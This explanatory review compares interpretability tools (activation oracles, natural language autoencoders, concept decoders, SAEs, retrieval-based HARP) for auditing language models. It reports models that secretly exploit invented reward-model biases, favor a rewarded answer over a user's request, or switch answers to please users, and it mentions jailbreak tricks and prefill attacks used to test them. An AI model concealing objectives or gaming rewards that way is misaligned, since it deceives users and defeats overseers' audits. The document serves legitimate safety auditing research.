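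The earlier methods were pipelines of one to four steps that their developers tuned by hand for each task. The oracle needed one question, although Karvonen and colleagues wrote two versions for each task and kept whichever did better on a separate set of prompts. Methods that only prompt the model remain competitive. The best of them has the model complete a user message that begins with words like "The secret is", and the oracle matched or beat it on only two of the three tasks.

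On all three tasks, an oracle trained only on the LatentQA data was within the margin of error of the best earlier method that used the model's internals, so the wider mixture does not fully explain the oracle's results. But it was much less stable, scoring 91 percent on gender with the best learning rate and 65 percent with the next best.

The choice of activations matters as much as the choice of method. On Taboo, that narrower oracle got 4.4 percent with the activations of the whole prompt and 21.6 percent with only the activation of the token that opens the assistant's turn. The gain is about as large as the full oracle's lead over the logit lens. Researchers who know the secret word can try different tokens until one works. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor can't, and they recommend the whole sequence as a default.

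### What the questions assume

The other two questions, like the Taboo question, specify what the oracle should look for. In one, the auditor asks for an "extra hidden instruction", and in the other, the auditor offers two answers to choose from. Success shows that the oracle can find a secret's content once an auditor knows that the secret exists and what form it takes. This is useful, and harder than detecting a named concept, because the auditor doesn't have to suggest that the word might be "moon". But the auditor must already have thought of a hidden word to ask for one.

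Another test by Karvonen and colleagues comes closer to open-ended discovery. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on risky financial advice, reckless advice about extreme sports, or bad medical advice, with ordinary chat making up half of each dataset. They then asked the original and fine-tuned versions of a model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and took the difference between the two versions' activations at each of the first ten tokens. The oracle received only these differences and the question "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" In one case, its answer referred to financial risk, which the request didn't mention.

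An auditing agent, which could also talk to both models, then read ten such answers and guessed the subject of the fine-tuning. A second language model graded the guess from 1 to 5. The agent averaged 2, which means it got the subject roughly right without noticing that the advice was bad. An earlier method for reading differences scored the same but, unlike the oracle, needed tuning on about a hundred sample outputs for each model. Agents that could only talk to the models did slightly worse. Most of the models behaved normally outside their special subject, so a higher grade may not have been possible.

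This question contains no hint of finance or medicine, so the result supports the claim that an oracle can supply a concept nobody named. However, the result depended largely on the subtraction, as in the invented example of the gold feature, and the subtraction requires access to the model from before the fine-tuning.

### Describing an activation without a question

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that oracles can only train on cases where researchers already know something about the activation. The training data is therefore narrow, and oracles must generalize to anything beyond it. An NLA avoids this by scoring a description on whether another model can rebuild the activation from it, which requires no knowledge of what the activation means.

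Both halves start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with the activation in place of one word's embedding, and writes four or five short paragraphs. The reconstructor keeps only the target model's layers up to the one the activation came from. It takes the description as input, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its values at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

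Write h for the activation, z for the description and R(z) for the reconstruction. The loss is the average squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction:

L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

The average runs over activations from a large collection of text and over the descriptions that the verbalizer might write for each one. Because a raw error is hard to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, where h̄ is the average activation:

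FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Suppose always guessing the average activation gives an error of 0.50, and the reconstructor's error is 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70.

Training has two stages, and the first is a warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut off passages at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize them. The verbalizer learns to produce each summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. For example, one passage about a purge at the Korean court in 1519 stops partway through the name of the Joseon dynasty. Opus listed its historical chronicle style, the coming account of a cabinet meeting, and the need to finish the name. The warm start alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

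The next stage uses reinforcement learning to train the verbalizer, because its output is a sequence of discrete words and the reconstruction error can't be backpropagated through them. The reconstructor can still learn by ordinary regression. In the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained for openly available models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, each is scored by the reconstructor's error, and training makes the better ones more likely. FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. The NLAs for three Claude models ended with an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8.

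FVE measures reconstruction, so whether it tracks usefulness has to be tested separately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wrote five tests, each based on something they knew the activation should contain, and scores on all five improved as FVE rose. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83 to 86 percent on a classification test for the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA. That NLA had the lowest FVE of the three but the best results on four of the five tests, so FVE is a poor guide for comparing NLAs for different models.

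An FVE of 0.7 also leaves 30 percent of the variance unexplained. The loss counts all variance equally, regardless of its meaning. If a thought changes the activation only slightly, mentioning it barely reduces the verbalizer's loss, even if it is the one thing an auditor wants to know. SAEs trained on squared error have the same weakness.

### Why the text stays readable

The loss does not require the text to be readable. Two large language models could develop a private code that reconstructs activations very well but makes the descriptions useless to anyone else. Something like this happened in early experiments without the warm start, where the text in some runs became garbled while FVE kept rising.

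The warm start prevents this by having the verbalizer begin with coherent English. Training also includes a KL term that penalizes the verbalizer for moving too far from the probabilities it started with. At the end of training, the verbalizer still writes in the style of the Opus summaries, using short paragraphs with topic headings.

Readable sentences could still contain a hidden code, for instance in the choice of synonyms or the order of points. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them or translating the whole text into French lowered FVE only a little, and the drop did not grow during training. So the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text. Cutting a description to two or three sentences, or removing contradictory claims, lowered FVE a lot,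 but those changes also remove content.

The verbalizer could also have learned to copy the original passage. It sometimes quotes sentences, but a description has fewer than 500 tokens and many training passages are longer, so it can't always copy the whole passage.

Writing quality fell steadily during training despite these safeguards, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that enough further training would produce a private code. Part of the decline may come from using the logarithm of the error in the reward. In informal experiments, descriptions at the same FVE were much better written without the logarithm, though training was slower.

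### Sentences instead of a fixed list

The first argument for NLAs over SAEs is that an SAE can only express an activation as a weighted sum of entries in its dictionary. If features for "Russian", "native speaker" and "user" are all active, the auditor still has to work out how they relate. The user might be Russian, or might be asking about native speakers of Russian. An NLA describes the activation in sentences, which can state the relation and can also name something too rare to have its own dictionary entry. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared NLA descriptions with the SAE features active on the same activations, the two generally agreed, but the descriptions were often more specific.

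Text is also easy to work with. An auditing agent can search or cluster thousands of descriptions, and an auditor can edit a description and use the reconstructor to test it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the rabbit couplet, this time in Opus 4.6. At the end of the first line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. When they scaled the difference up enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme and most often ended on "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

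Putting the word "mouse" into a description might simply make the model more likely to write "mouse", but another experiment avoids this objection. A system prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earn a reward, and the model then gave even numbers to a user who had asked for an odd one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token and steered the model with the resulting difference in activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did without steering or with a random vector. The edit doesn't mention odd numbers, so the description seems to have captured something the model used to choose its answer. The behavior was fragile and did not appear when they tried the same prompt on the public version of the model.

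Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer free to write any sentence could add its own inferences and describe structure that isn't in the activation. They also acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of the activation led to a given sentence. An SAE's encoder lists every feature that passes its threshold, but a verbalizer mentions only four or five things, and the auditor can't see what it left out.

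### How much an unprompted statement is worth

The other argument is that an unprompted mention of Russian should be stronger evidence than an oracle's "yes" to a question about it.

Bayes' rule makes the argument more exact. The odds that a concept is present, after someone reads a statement about it, are the earlier odds multiplied by a ratio:

P(statement | concept present) / P(statement | concept absent)

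In a hypothetical example, one activation in a hundred represents the user as Russian. An oracle asked directly about this outputs "yes" for 90 percent of those activations and 30 percent of the others. The ratio of these rates is 3, so a "yes" raises the probability that the activation represents the user as Russian from 1 percent to about 3 percent. A verbalizer's output mentions Russian for only 30 percent of the activations that contain it, but for just 0.5 percent of the rest. That ratio is 60, so a mention raises the probability to about 38 percent. The verbalizer misses more than two thirds of the cases, but a mention from it is much stronger evidence than a "yes" from the oracle. The lack of a mention is only weak evidence that the activation doesn't represent the user as Russian, because the verbalizer usually omits this even when it is present.

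All of this depends on how often the verbalizer makes the statement when the concept is absent, and the warm start could raise that rate. Its prompt directed Opus to focus on what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" where the text ends, and suggested kinds of feature to consider, including genre, grammatical constraints, the momentum of an argument and expressions of uncertainty. The last item on Opus's list always had to describe the end of the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves say this prompt "leads the witness".

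Neither the prompt given to Opus nor the fixed prompt that the verbalizer receives in use mentions Russian. Both are the same for every activation, so they can't explain why one activation produces the word "Russian" and another doesn't. The argument therefore holds for specific and unusual content, but it is much weaker for the kinds of statement that the Opus prompt asked for. A verbalizer will tend to comment on genre and the next few words whatever the activation contains, and if it describes the model as expecting or considering something, that wording comes from the instructions to Opus.

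A subtler problem is that Opus wrote its summaries by reading the text and guessing what a language model would find important, without seeing any activations. For example, if a message is in slightly unusual English, the target model's activation might encode only the unusual phrasing, while Opus, reading similar messages, writes that the author is probably not a native speaker. A verbalizer trained on those summaries could add the same inference to its description unprompted, even though the inference came from Opus and not the target model.

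Reinforcement learning should discourage such additions when they make the reconstruction worse, but false claims about the text were about as common at the end of training as at the start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried to limit the bias by using mostly ordinary documents for the warm start, since these contain no assistant whose thoughts Opus could speculate about, but they did not study the bias closely. One could measure it by training two verbalizers from differently worded summaries and checking which statements both make.

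An auditor can partly check for the problem without retraining anything by counting how often a statement appears where it shouldn't. Of 50 ordinary coding sessions, for example, only 2 had NLA descriptions suggesting that the model thought it was being tested, and both of those sessions were about designing tests.

### From verbalizer back to oracle

If an NLA's verbalizer has learned to read activations in general, it should also be a good starting point for an oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the Opus 4.6 verbalizer at four points in its training and fine-tuned each version on the LatentQA data. They compared the results with those from PastLens, a simpler preparation in which a model receives an activation and learns to write out up to 50 of the tokens that came before it.

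All the oracles that started from a verbalizer beat one that started from plain Opus 4.6. But more reinforcement learning did not reliably help, and the warm-start version sometimes beat later ones. PastLens was often about as good, and it is simpler and takes less compute. But after two or three million training passages, the PastLens oracles tried to reproduce the preceding text on one test instead of answering the question.

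Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are encouraged that the skill transfers at all, but they don't currently recommend NLAs as a practical route to a good oracle. The stage that doubled FVE also didn't produce clearly better oracles than the warm start, which is just training on summaries. This weakens the idea that reconstruction teaches a deeper kind of reading, although the fine-tuning used only one narrow dataset and may have hidden some of the difference.

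### Answering through a short list of concepts

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. The system answers questions as an oracle does, but it receives information about the activation only through a short list of concepts that an auditor can inspect.

The encoder resembles an SAE's. It compares the activation, a, with 32,768 learned directions, keeps the 16 strongest matches at each token, and turns them back into a vector:

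a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc a + b_enc)

The decoder, a fine-tuned copy of the target model, receives a′ and the question but not the original activation. The encoder does not receive the question, so it has to select concepts that will be useful whatever the auditor asks. This gives it some of the neutrality that supporters value in a fixed dictionary.

This encoder learns by helping the decoder predict text, unlike an SAE's. Huang and colleagues split web passages into three parts of 16 tokens each. The target model, Llama 3.1 8B, read the first two, and the decoder had to predict the third from the concepts active in the second. After 72 million tokens, they froze the encoder and trained the decoder on questions about what the model assumes about a user, such as the user's job or marital status. They kept gender and age for testing. On these, the system did about as well as a LatentQA decoder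 that could read the entire activation. A version with an ordinary SAE as its encoder did poorly, so the encoder and decoder apparently need to learn together.

Other tests gave mixed results. In one, Huang and colleagues tricked Llama into giving dangerous instructions and asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about. When the trick presented the instructions as part of a dream, the decoder recognized the harmful request half the time, and no other method reached 30 percent. In a more complicated trick, three people took turns saying a word. There, the list of 16 concepts lost too much information, and removing it more than tripled the score, even though the decoder had never trained without it. The answers depended on the wording, so Huang and colleagues report the best of three phrasings for each method.

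The test closest to open-ended discovery used 58 concepts, such as oceans or denim. Huang and colleagues added each concept's direction to the activations of the message "Hi." and asked whether the assistant was thinking about anything specific. Their decoder named the concept far more often than either the LatentQA decoder or Llama itself. But when they looked only at the labels of the 16 best-matching directions, an ordinary SAE's labels were more often directly relevant. They conclude that a standard SAE may still be the best dictionary for studying activations.

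The design adds a way to trace an answer. Llama refuses requests for bomb-making instructions and usually cites the user's safety. When Huang and colleagues asked whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the strongest concepts had a label that included "legal or formal contexts, circumstances of responsibility". They treat this as independent evidence because the labels come from a separate process.

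The independence is limited because the decoder's input included the same concept. The question also suggests self-interest as a motive. The full label begins with full stops and ends with references to future events, so the concept might also be active on many harmless requests. An auditor would need to rule that out before concluding anything about liability.

Another of their examples has better support. Llama often claims that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked which non-numerical concepts the model was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30 percent of the time, and concepts related to dates were among the strongest in more than 90 percent of cases. Earlier work found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error, so an intervention on the model itself supports both the decoder's answer and the list of strongest concepts.

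## The case that both mostly retrieve text

SAEs and decoders both learn from large collections of text. Some researchers suspect that the tools mostly retrieve text, either from these collections or from the prompt under study. If so, an auditor who uses them might learn nothing that searching the collections or reading the prompt wouldn't show.

Balasubramanian and Feizi compare both tools to a lossy database. Concepts that were rare in the training texts may be lost in the compression, and only retraining can restore them. Their alternative, Hypothesis-driven Agentic Retrieval and Probing (HARP), keeps the activations and the passages they came from and has a language model search them.

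### How HARP searches

Balasubramanian and Feizi ran Google's Gemma 2 9B on about 3,900 documents from The Pile, a public collection of web pages, code, scientific papers and other text. They stored the activation at every token and the words around it, which gave them 26 million pairs. They subtracted the average from each activation, because what all activations share would otherwise dominate the search.

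The agent, GPT-4o-mini, receives a target activation but not the text that produced it. It finds concepts by repeating these steps:

1. It looks up the ten or so stored activations closest to the target and reads their passages. The search ignores the ten directions along which activations vary most, since these carry little content, and it can skip punctuation and common words.
2. It proposes a concept that several of the passages share, such as music.
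3. It averages the activations of the passages that fit, and can subtract the average of some that don't. The result, scaled to length 1, is the concept's direction, u.
4. It removes this direction from the target activation, a:

   a′ = a − (a · u)u

5. It looks up the neighbors of a′. If their passages are still about music, the agent redefines the concept or removes several related directions at once. If they are about something else, it accepts the concept and continues from there.

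In an invented example with three numbers, the target is (6, 3, 1) and the direction for music is (1, 0, 0). Their dot product is 6, so removing the direction leaves (0, 3, 1), and the next lookup returns passages that match the second number. Without step 4, the agent would keep finding passages about music.

Every concept comes with its direction and a record of the lookups, so an auditor can check the agent's work. But the test in step 5 is less strict than it looks, because the agent must return a fixed number of concepts and is instructed to keep its best attempt if a theme persists.

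### Finding the topics of a passage

For the discovery test, Balasubramanian and Feizi used 200 summaries of bills from the US Congress and 200 short Wikipedia passages. They averaged the activations of all the tokens in each text and used each method to extract five main concepts from the average. A language model then scored how well the five concepts together covered what the text was about. HARP's coverage score was 1.9 times the SAE's and 1.6 times the oracle's. The oracle's concepts were also more repetitive, with 24% on the bills and 31% on Wikipedia nearly duplicating an earlier one, compared with less than about 10% for HARP and the SAE.

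This test measures how well a method recovers a passage's topics, which anyone who had read the passage could name. It doesn't measure whether a method finds hidden reasoning, most of which would be lost in averaging over tokens. In a 300-token passage, a direction that appears at one token with strength 30 has an average strength of 0.1, while one that appears at every token with strength 3 has an average strength of 3.

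The comparison also disadvantages the SAE. HARP's agent gets the retrieved passages, but the model that interprets the SAE's features gets only their labels, which were often generic. An auditor searching a dictionary by hand would also read the top-activating examples. HARP's instructions also list sample concepts at the right level of generality, including "Law and Crime" and "Politics and Government", which suit a test on legislation.

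HARP did badly on the bills at first because the collection contained too few legal documents. Balasubramanian and Feizi added a small set of them, none from the test, and performance recovered. As they point out, this is an advantage over SAEs and oracles, which would need retraining. But they knew the test consisted of bills, whereas an auditor looking for something unexpected doesn't know which documents are missing.

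### Secret words, gender and named concepts

The other tests involve concepts or secrets that the researchers specified in advance:

| Test | SAE | Activation oracle | HARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word of a Taboo model, exact or related guess | 51% | 80% | 73% |
| Gender that a fine-tuned model assumes for the user, accuracy | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Detecting a named concept, AUC | 0.704 | 0.877 | 0.892 |
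| The same, against closely related texts only, AUC | 0.693 | 0.756 | 0.856 |

AUC is the probability that a method scores a random text that contains the concept higher than a random text that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

To identify a secret word, HARP does a single lookup, reads the ten passages it retrieves, and guesses the word from their common theme. Balasubramanian and Feizi take its 73 percent result as direct evidence that the oracle's success is largely retrieval. The result shows that a nearest-neighbor search can do most of the oracle's job on this task, but the oracle could reach the same answers another way. The secret word also appears in neither the prompt nor the reply. The stored passages supply a name for it, but the activation determines which passages HARP retrieves.

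For gender and named concepts, HARP's agent writes 25 pairs of sentences, such as "The doctor said she would call back" and the same sentence with "he", and uses the difference between the average activations of the two versions as a probe. It doesn't search HARP's stored texts. These results therefore confirm that simple probes work well when somebody supplies the concept, but they have little bearing on whether SAEs and oracles are compressed databases.

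Balasubramanian and Feizi report no error bars, though they state that all the effects are statistically significant. This is doubtful for the narrowest gaps. On roughly 400 gender prompts, HARP and the oracle differ by three percentage points, with a standard error of about two. On 200 secret-word trials, they differ by seven points, with a standard error of about four. The safest conclusion is that HARP and the oracle did about equally well, which is enough to support the argument that retrieval is a serious competitor.

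The oracle's 80 percent is not comparable to the 21 percent that Karvonen and colleagues reported for the same 20 models. Balasubramanian and Feizi accept related words, such as "music" for "song" or "fire" for "flame", which Karvonen and colleagues don't mention doing. They also give the oracle the activation of a single token at the start of the assistant's turn, which works better on this task than the whole-prompt activations used for the 21 percent. The prompts and layers differ as well. Balasubramanian and Feizi don't report exact matches separately, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

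### Text inversion

The other suspicion is that an oracle performs text inversion, meaning it recovers the text from the activations and bases its answer on that. The context prediction task in its training may encourage this. Suppose a model mentions modular arithmetic, then writes "Wait", and the oracle answers that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic. The answer may be correct, but the oracle could have recovered the phrase "modular arithmetic" and guessed the uncertainty, as a reader of the text could.

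*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) introduces three tests in which nearby words do not help. The publicly released oracles for Alibaba's Qwen3 models scored at or near chance on all three.

In one test, the model received an arithmetic problem, and the oracle had to predict the answer before the model had written anything. The oracle kept giving the same few numbers, mainly 10 and 12, whether the right answer was 138 or −8,369. The researchers did not check if the right number still ranked high among the oracle's possible answers.

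Another test used questions on which the model changed its answer to match the user's stated preference, then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle received the activations of the whole reply and distinguished these cases from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.60. A probe reached 0.77, but this figure is probably too high because the researchers scored the probe on its own training examples.

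The remaining test is the cleanest, because the words are identical in both conditions. The model worked on problems that were either complete or lacked a necessary fact. For example, one version gave the length and width of a swimming pool, while another gave only its floor area. The researchers took phrases that occurred in both kinds of reply, such as "No, because it's a". In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same verdict for both conditions. It never identified the missing fact, and it reported missing information 59 percent of the time when the problem was complete. This failure could also mean that the activations at those few tokens didn't contain the difference.

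Jakkli and colleagues also asked the oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10 percent of its answers were correct and specific. After they removed the cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text, about 5 percent remained (roughly 100 out of 2,300). To test those successes, they edited the earlier reasoning but kept the tokens under study the same. In one case, the model was using an algebraic identity to check that 17 × 23 = 391, and they changed the reasoning to check the last digit instead. The oracle's answer changed accordingly, but "units digit" appeared right before the tokens they had given it. In every correct update among the 15 edited cases, the relevant words likewise appeared right before those tokens.

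Jakkli and colleagues describe a related problem, which is that an oracle has its own knowledge. Qwen3 models have learned facts about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests that they tend to leave out of their answers to users, and the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of such a model. When the researchers asked the oracle what the model was hiding, its answers sometimes revealed more without any activations than with them. They recommend that every evaluation of an oracle include a run without activations.

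Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, dispute part of this. They attribute the poor result on user preferences largely to calibration, because Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. On their own version of the task, an oracle's accuracy was 0.50, but its AUC was 0.83 because it usually gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct. But Jakkli and colleagues also reported AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold for answering "Yes", so calibration can't explain their 0.60, though the difference between the two tasks might.

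Their stronger objection is that the reason a model changes course may be spread over dozens of tokens, which puts an oracle that receives only the last activation at a disadvantage. On one such task, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 with the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. With 50, it beat Qwen3-8B, the model it was made from, even though Qwen3-8B could read the full text. The score is still low, but text inversion alone doesn't easily explain it.

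Bauer and colleagues also added training questions meant to be hard to answer from nearby text. A language model splits the target model's written reasoning in two and asks about the second part, while the oracle receives activations only from the first. These questions helped more than their other changes to the training, although they call the overall gain in capability marginal. They also concede that in many settings an auditor can learn the same thing by reading the model's written reasoning.

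### Predicting what an edit will change

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the tools help an auditor who can already read the conversation. All four researchers had also worked on the original oracle paper, so they had no obvious reason to want a negative result.

Claude Opus 4.6 first looked for unexpected patterns in the behavior of ordinary models by reading 30 replies to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations. It then edited the prompts and measured how often each pattern still occurred. For example, in 26 of 30 replies, Google's Gemma 3 27B claimed that a function called with the numbers 10 and 2 would return values from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. After Opus renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in only 1 of 30 replies.

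Each test item was a claim that a particular edit would change how often a particular behavior occurred by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. A second model, the predictor, read the conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In separate runs, it could also use one of three tools up to five times. It could question an activation oracle, read NLA descriptions at up to 32 tokens per call, or see the labels of the 15 most active SAE features at each of up to 32 tokens per call.

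None of the tools helped. These are the AUC scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma:

| Predictor | Conversation only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

The result was the same on Qwen3-8B, with different numbers of calls and tokens, and in an overnight run where Claude Fable 5 tried to optimize each tool's prompts and settings.

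Karvonen and colleagues looked for the reason in the NLA's descriptions. These usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the resulting behavior, but hardly ever stated that one caused the other. The descriptions given to the predictor contained an explicit causal statement for only three of the 479 claims in which the edit did change the behavior (0.6 percent). Checking the descriptions of every token raised this to 1.2 percent. Weaker hints were more common, appearing for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones. Adding these hints to the prediction from the conversation raised its AUC by only 0.001, so they were almost entirely redundant.

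The descriptions changed the predictor's estimates, but they made them worse about as often as they improved them. In one helpful case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The edit added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. No NLA description mentioned whether a model can generate text, so the predictor correctly lowered its estimate of the chance that the edit would matter. In another case, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned, because the name was a default value elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions referred to famous streamers, which led the predictor to dismiss the default value as the cause.

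A supporter could reply that the tools are for suggesting hypotheses, whereas this test requires choosing the right one from several. Karvonen and colleagues therefore reexamined four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used an NLA to explain a behavior. They described each behavior, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60 percent of attempts. One case was the Russian reply to an English message, which was caused by training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. Claude Opus 4.1 gave this as its first guess in nine of ten attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in three of ten.

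The evidence covers only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers. Still, it weakens the idea that an auditor would never have thought of these causes. Karvonen and colleagues accept that the tools can help generate hypotheses in other work, such as scanning many conversations or examining a fine-tuned model.

The main experiment is limited to causes that an edit to the prompt can change. This favors the reader of the conversation, because those causes are always visible in the text. A tool could help only by showing which of the visible details influenced the model. Karvonen and colleagues argue that failure on this test is still a bad sign for harder questions, such as whether a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested affected its behavior.

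### Secrets that appear in no text

The natural reply to the text-inversion concern is that oracles have recovered secrets that were not in the prompt, such as the Taboo words and the user's gender. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the same tools do well in auditing games because narrow fine-tuning makes a model represent something that doesn't fit its prompt. An auditor can then look for concepts that are active at the start of the reply but appear nowhere in the conversation. With ordinary behavior, no concept stands out in this way.

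The original oracle paper includes a test designed for this dispute. Karvonen and colleagues credit the worry about text inversion to Li and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned models on facts about fictional people and then used prompts that contained only a name. Karvonen and colleagues shuffled the facts so that an oracle could not infer the answers from the name. A model might learn, for example, that Ahmed Hassan comes from Italy and likes jollof rice. When asked for details such as a person's favorite food or sport, oracles for three openly available models were right about 14 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for untrained copies. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80 percent of such questions correctly, so the oracles recovered only a small part of what the models had learned.

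Jakkli and colleagues themselves found an exception in which the oracle did more than reconstruct the text. When they added a weak "pirate" direction to a model's activations, the oracle detected the change while the model's text still looked normal to a language model reading it.

These results count against text inversion as a complete explanation, but HARP also recovered secret words that were in no prompt. The results therefore don't rebut the argument that a collection of ordinary text can replace a trained tool. Supporters point to audits in which an agent with an NLA uncovered a model's hidden behavior without access to the training data that had caused it. But HARP doesn't need that data either, and Balasubramanian and Feizi did not try it on an audit of this kind.

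## Which method finds what auditors did not expect

Audits of model organisms come closer to open-ended discovery than tests with a named concept, because the auditor has to work out what to ask. Three studies used the same organism, the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that learned of 52 invented reward-model biases and secretly exploits them. Human teams audited it in March 2025, agents with SAEs a few months later, and agents with an SAE or an NLA in May 2026.

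### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), trained the model and gave it to four teams who knew nothing about its training. The teams first looked for anything concerning, then had to explain why the model ended poems with a verse about the poem itself and list other behaviors with the same cause. The model did this because it does whatever it has learned reward models rate highly, even if users dislike it. Marks and colleagues trained the model's behavior on 47 of the 52 biases, and it came to exploit the other five as well.

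Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data. The pretraining sample contained 4.5 million texts, and one in 10,000 was a synthetic document about the biases. The fourth team, from outside Anthropic, could only send messages to the model. Some teams used prefill attacks, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue.

| Team | Access | How it found the biases | Hours elapsed | Researcher-hours |
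|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data and SAEs | An SAE feature for reward-model bias | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data and SAEs | SAE features and prefill attacks, then a feature for reward-model bias | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no SAEs | Prefill attacks, then a keyword search of the data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Messages only | Did not find them | Over 14 | Over 70 |

The auditor on team 1 gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at the features active on the final period. After looking through almost 200 features, the auditor found one whose top-activating examples included the synthetic documents. The teams with data all solved the game in the open-ended phase, without needing the hint about poems.

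The table makes SAEs look faster than they were. Marks and colleagues had planned only one team with SAEs, but they split it after one member found the documents in 90 minutes. That person and anyone who had seen the solution became team 1, and everyone else became team 2. Team 1's time is therefore the time of the fastest person in a larger group, and team 2 took longer than the team without SAEs. The teams also differed in size and experience.

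Marks and colleagues first thought that the SAE had revealed knowledge the model was hiding. They then ran a semantic search, which ranks texts by similarity of meaning, using team 1's sentence as the query. The search used a small open-source model and had no access to the audited model, but its 20th result was a synthetic document. The SAE feature might therefore have responded only to text about AI behavior.

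Marks and colleagues also found inputs for which the SAE worked and the search did not. The search usually failed on examples such as a transcript in which the model puts chocolate in a recipe, because they don't resemble a document about reward models. A feature for reward-model bias was still active on several of these examples. The clearest case is the token that opens the assistant's turn. Across 100 ordinary chats, 83 of the SAE's million features were active on more than 90 percent of these tokens, and two of the 83 concerned reward-model bias. An auditor could read all 83 without knowing what to look for. However, Marks and colleagues thought to check this token only after seeing such a feature there, so it is unclear whether a blind auditor would have checked it.

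### An SAE trained without the documents

The SAEs in the human game were trained on the same data the teams received, including the synthetic documents. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced the human teams with a language model agent, which solved the game in 13 percent of runs. Pooling the findings of many runs raised this to 42 percent.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the organism's own data but failed with one trained on texts without the synthetic documents. The second SAE had no clear feature for reward-model bias.

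We would expect this from how SAEs are trained. Ordinary text often mentions recipes and chocolate but never an invented study of reward models, so a feature for that study would not reduce the reconstruction error. Even if such a feature existed, its top-activating examples would come from ordinary text and would not lead an agent to the synthetic documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that an SAE may work mainly as a complicated search engine for incriminating training data. They also worry that it may miss concepts that are rare in the SAE's training texts or that a model forms by combining information from many documents.

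A developer can avoid this failure by training an SAE on the model's own data, but anyone with that data can also search it directly, as team 3 did. An SAE would be more valuable if it found an objective that no document states. Auditors can't use this organism to test whether one can, because its documents describe the biases explicitly.

### The concept behind the chocolate

For the NLA experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditing agent, after checking that it had no knowledge of the paper about the original game. The agent could talk to the organism and, depending on the condition, also had an SAE, an NLA, a search tool for the training data, or some combination of these. It had to report the root cause of the misalignment and as many resulting behaviors as it could find.

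The SAE and the NLA were both trained on generic text without the synthetic documents, and both used activations from the same layer, just before the middle of the model. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. A winning report could show that the model organism had learned about its biases as a documented phenomenon by naming the fictitious paper, finding the training documents, or citing evidence from the activations that the organism classifies its own behavior as reward-model bias.

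The results depended on which training data the agent could search. The percentages in the first row come from Anthropic's summary of the experiment:

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents won 12 to 15 percent of the time, against less than 3 percent without the NLA | No reliable gain |
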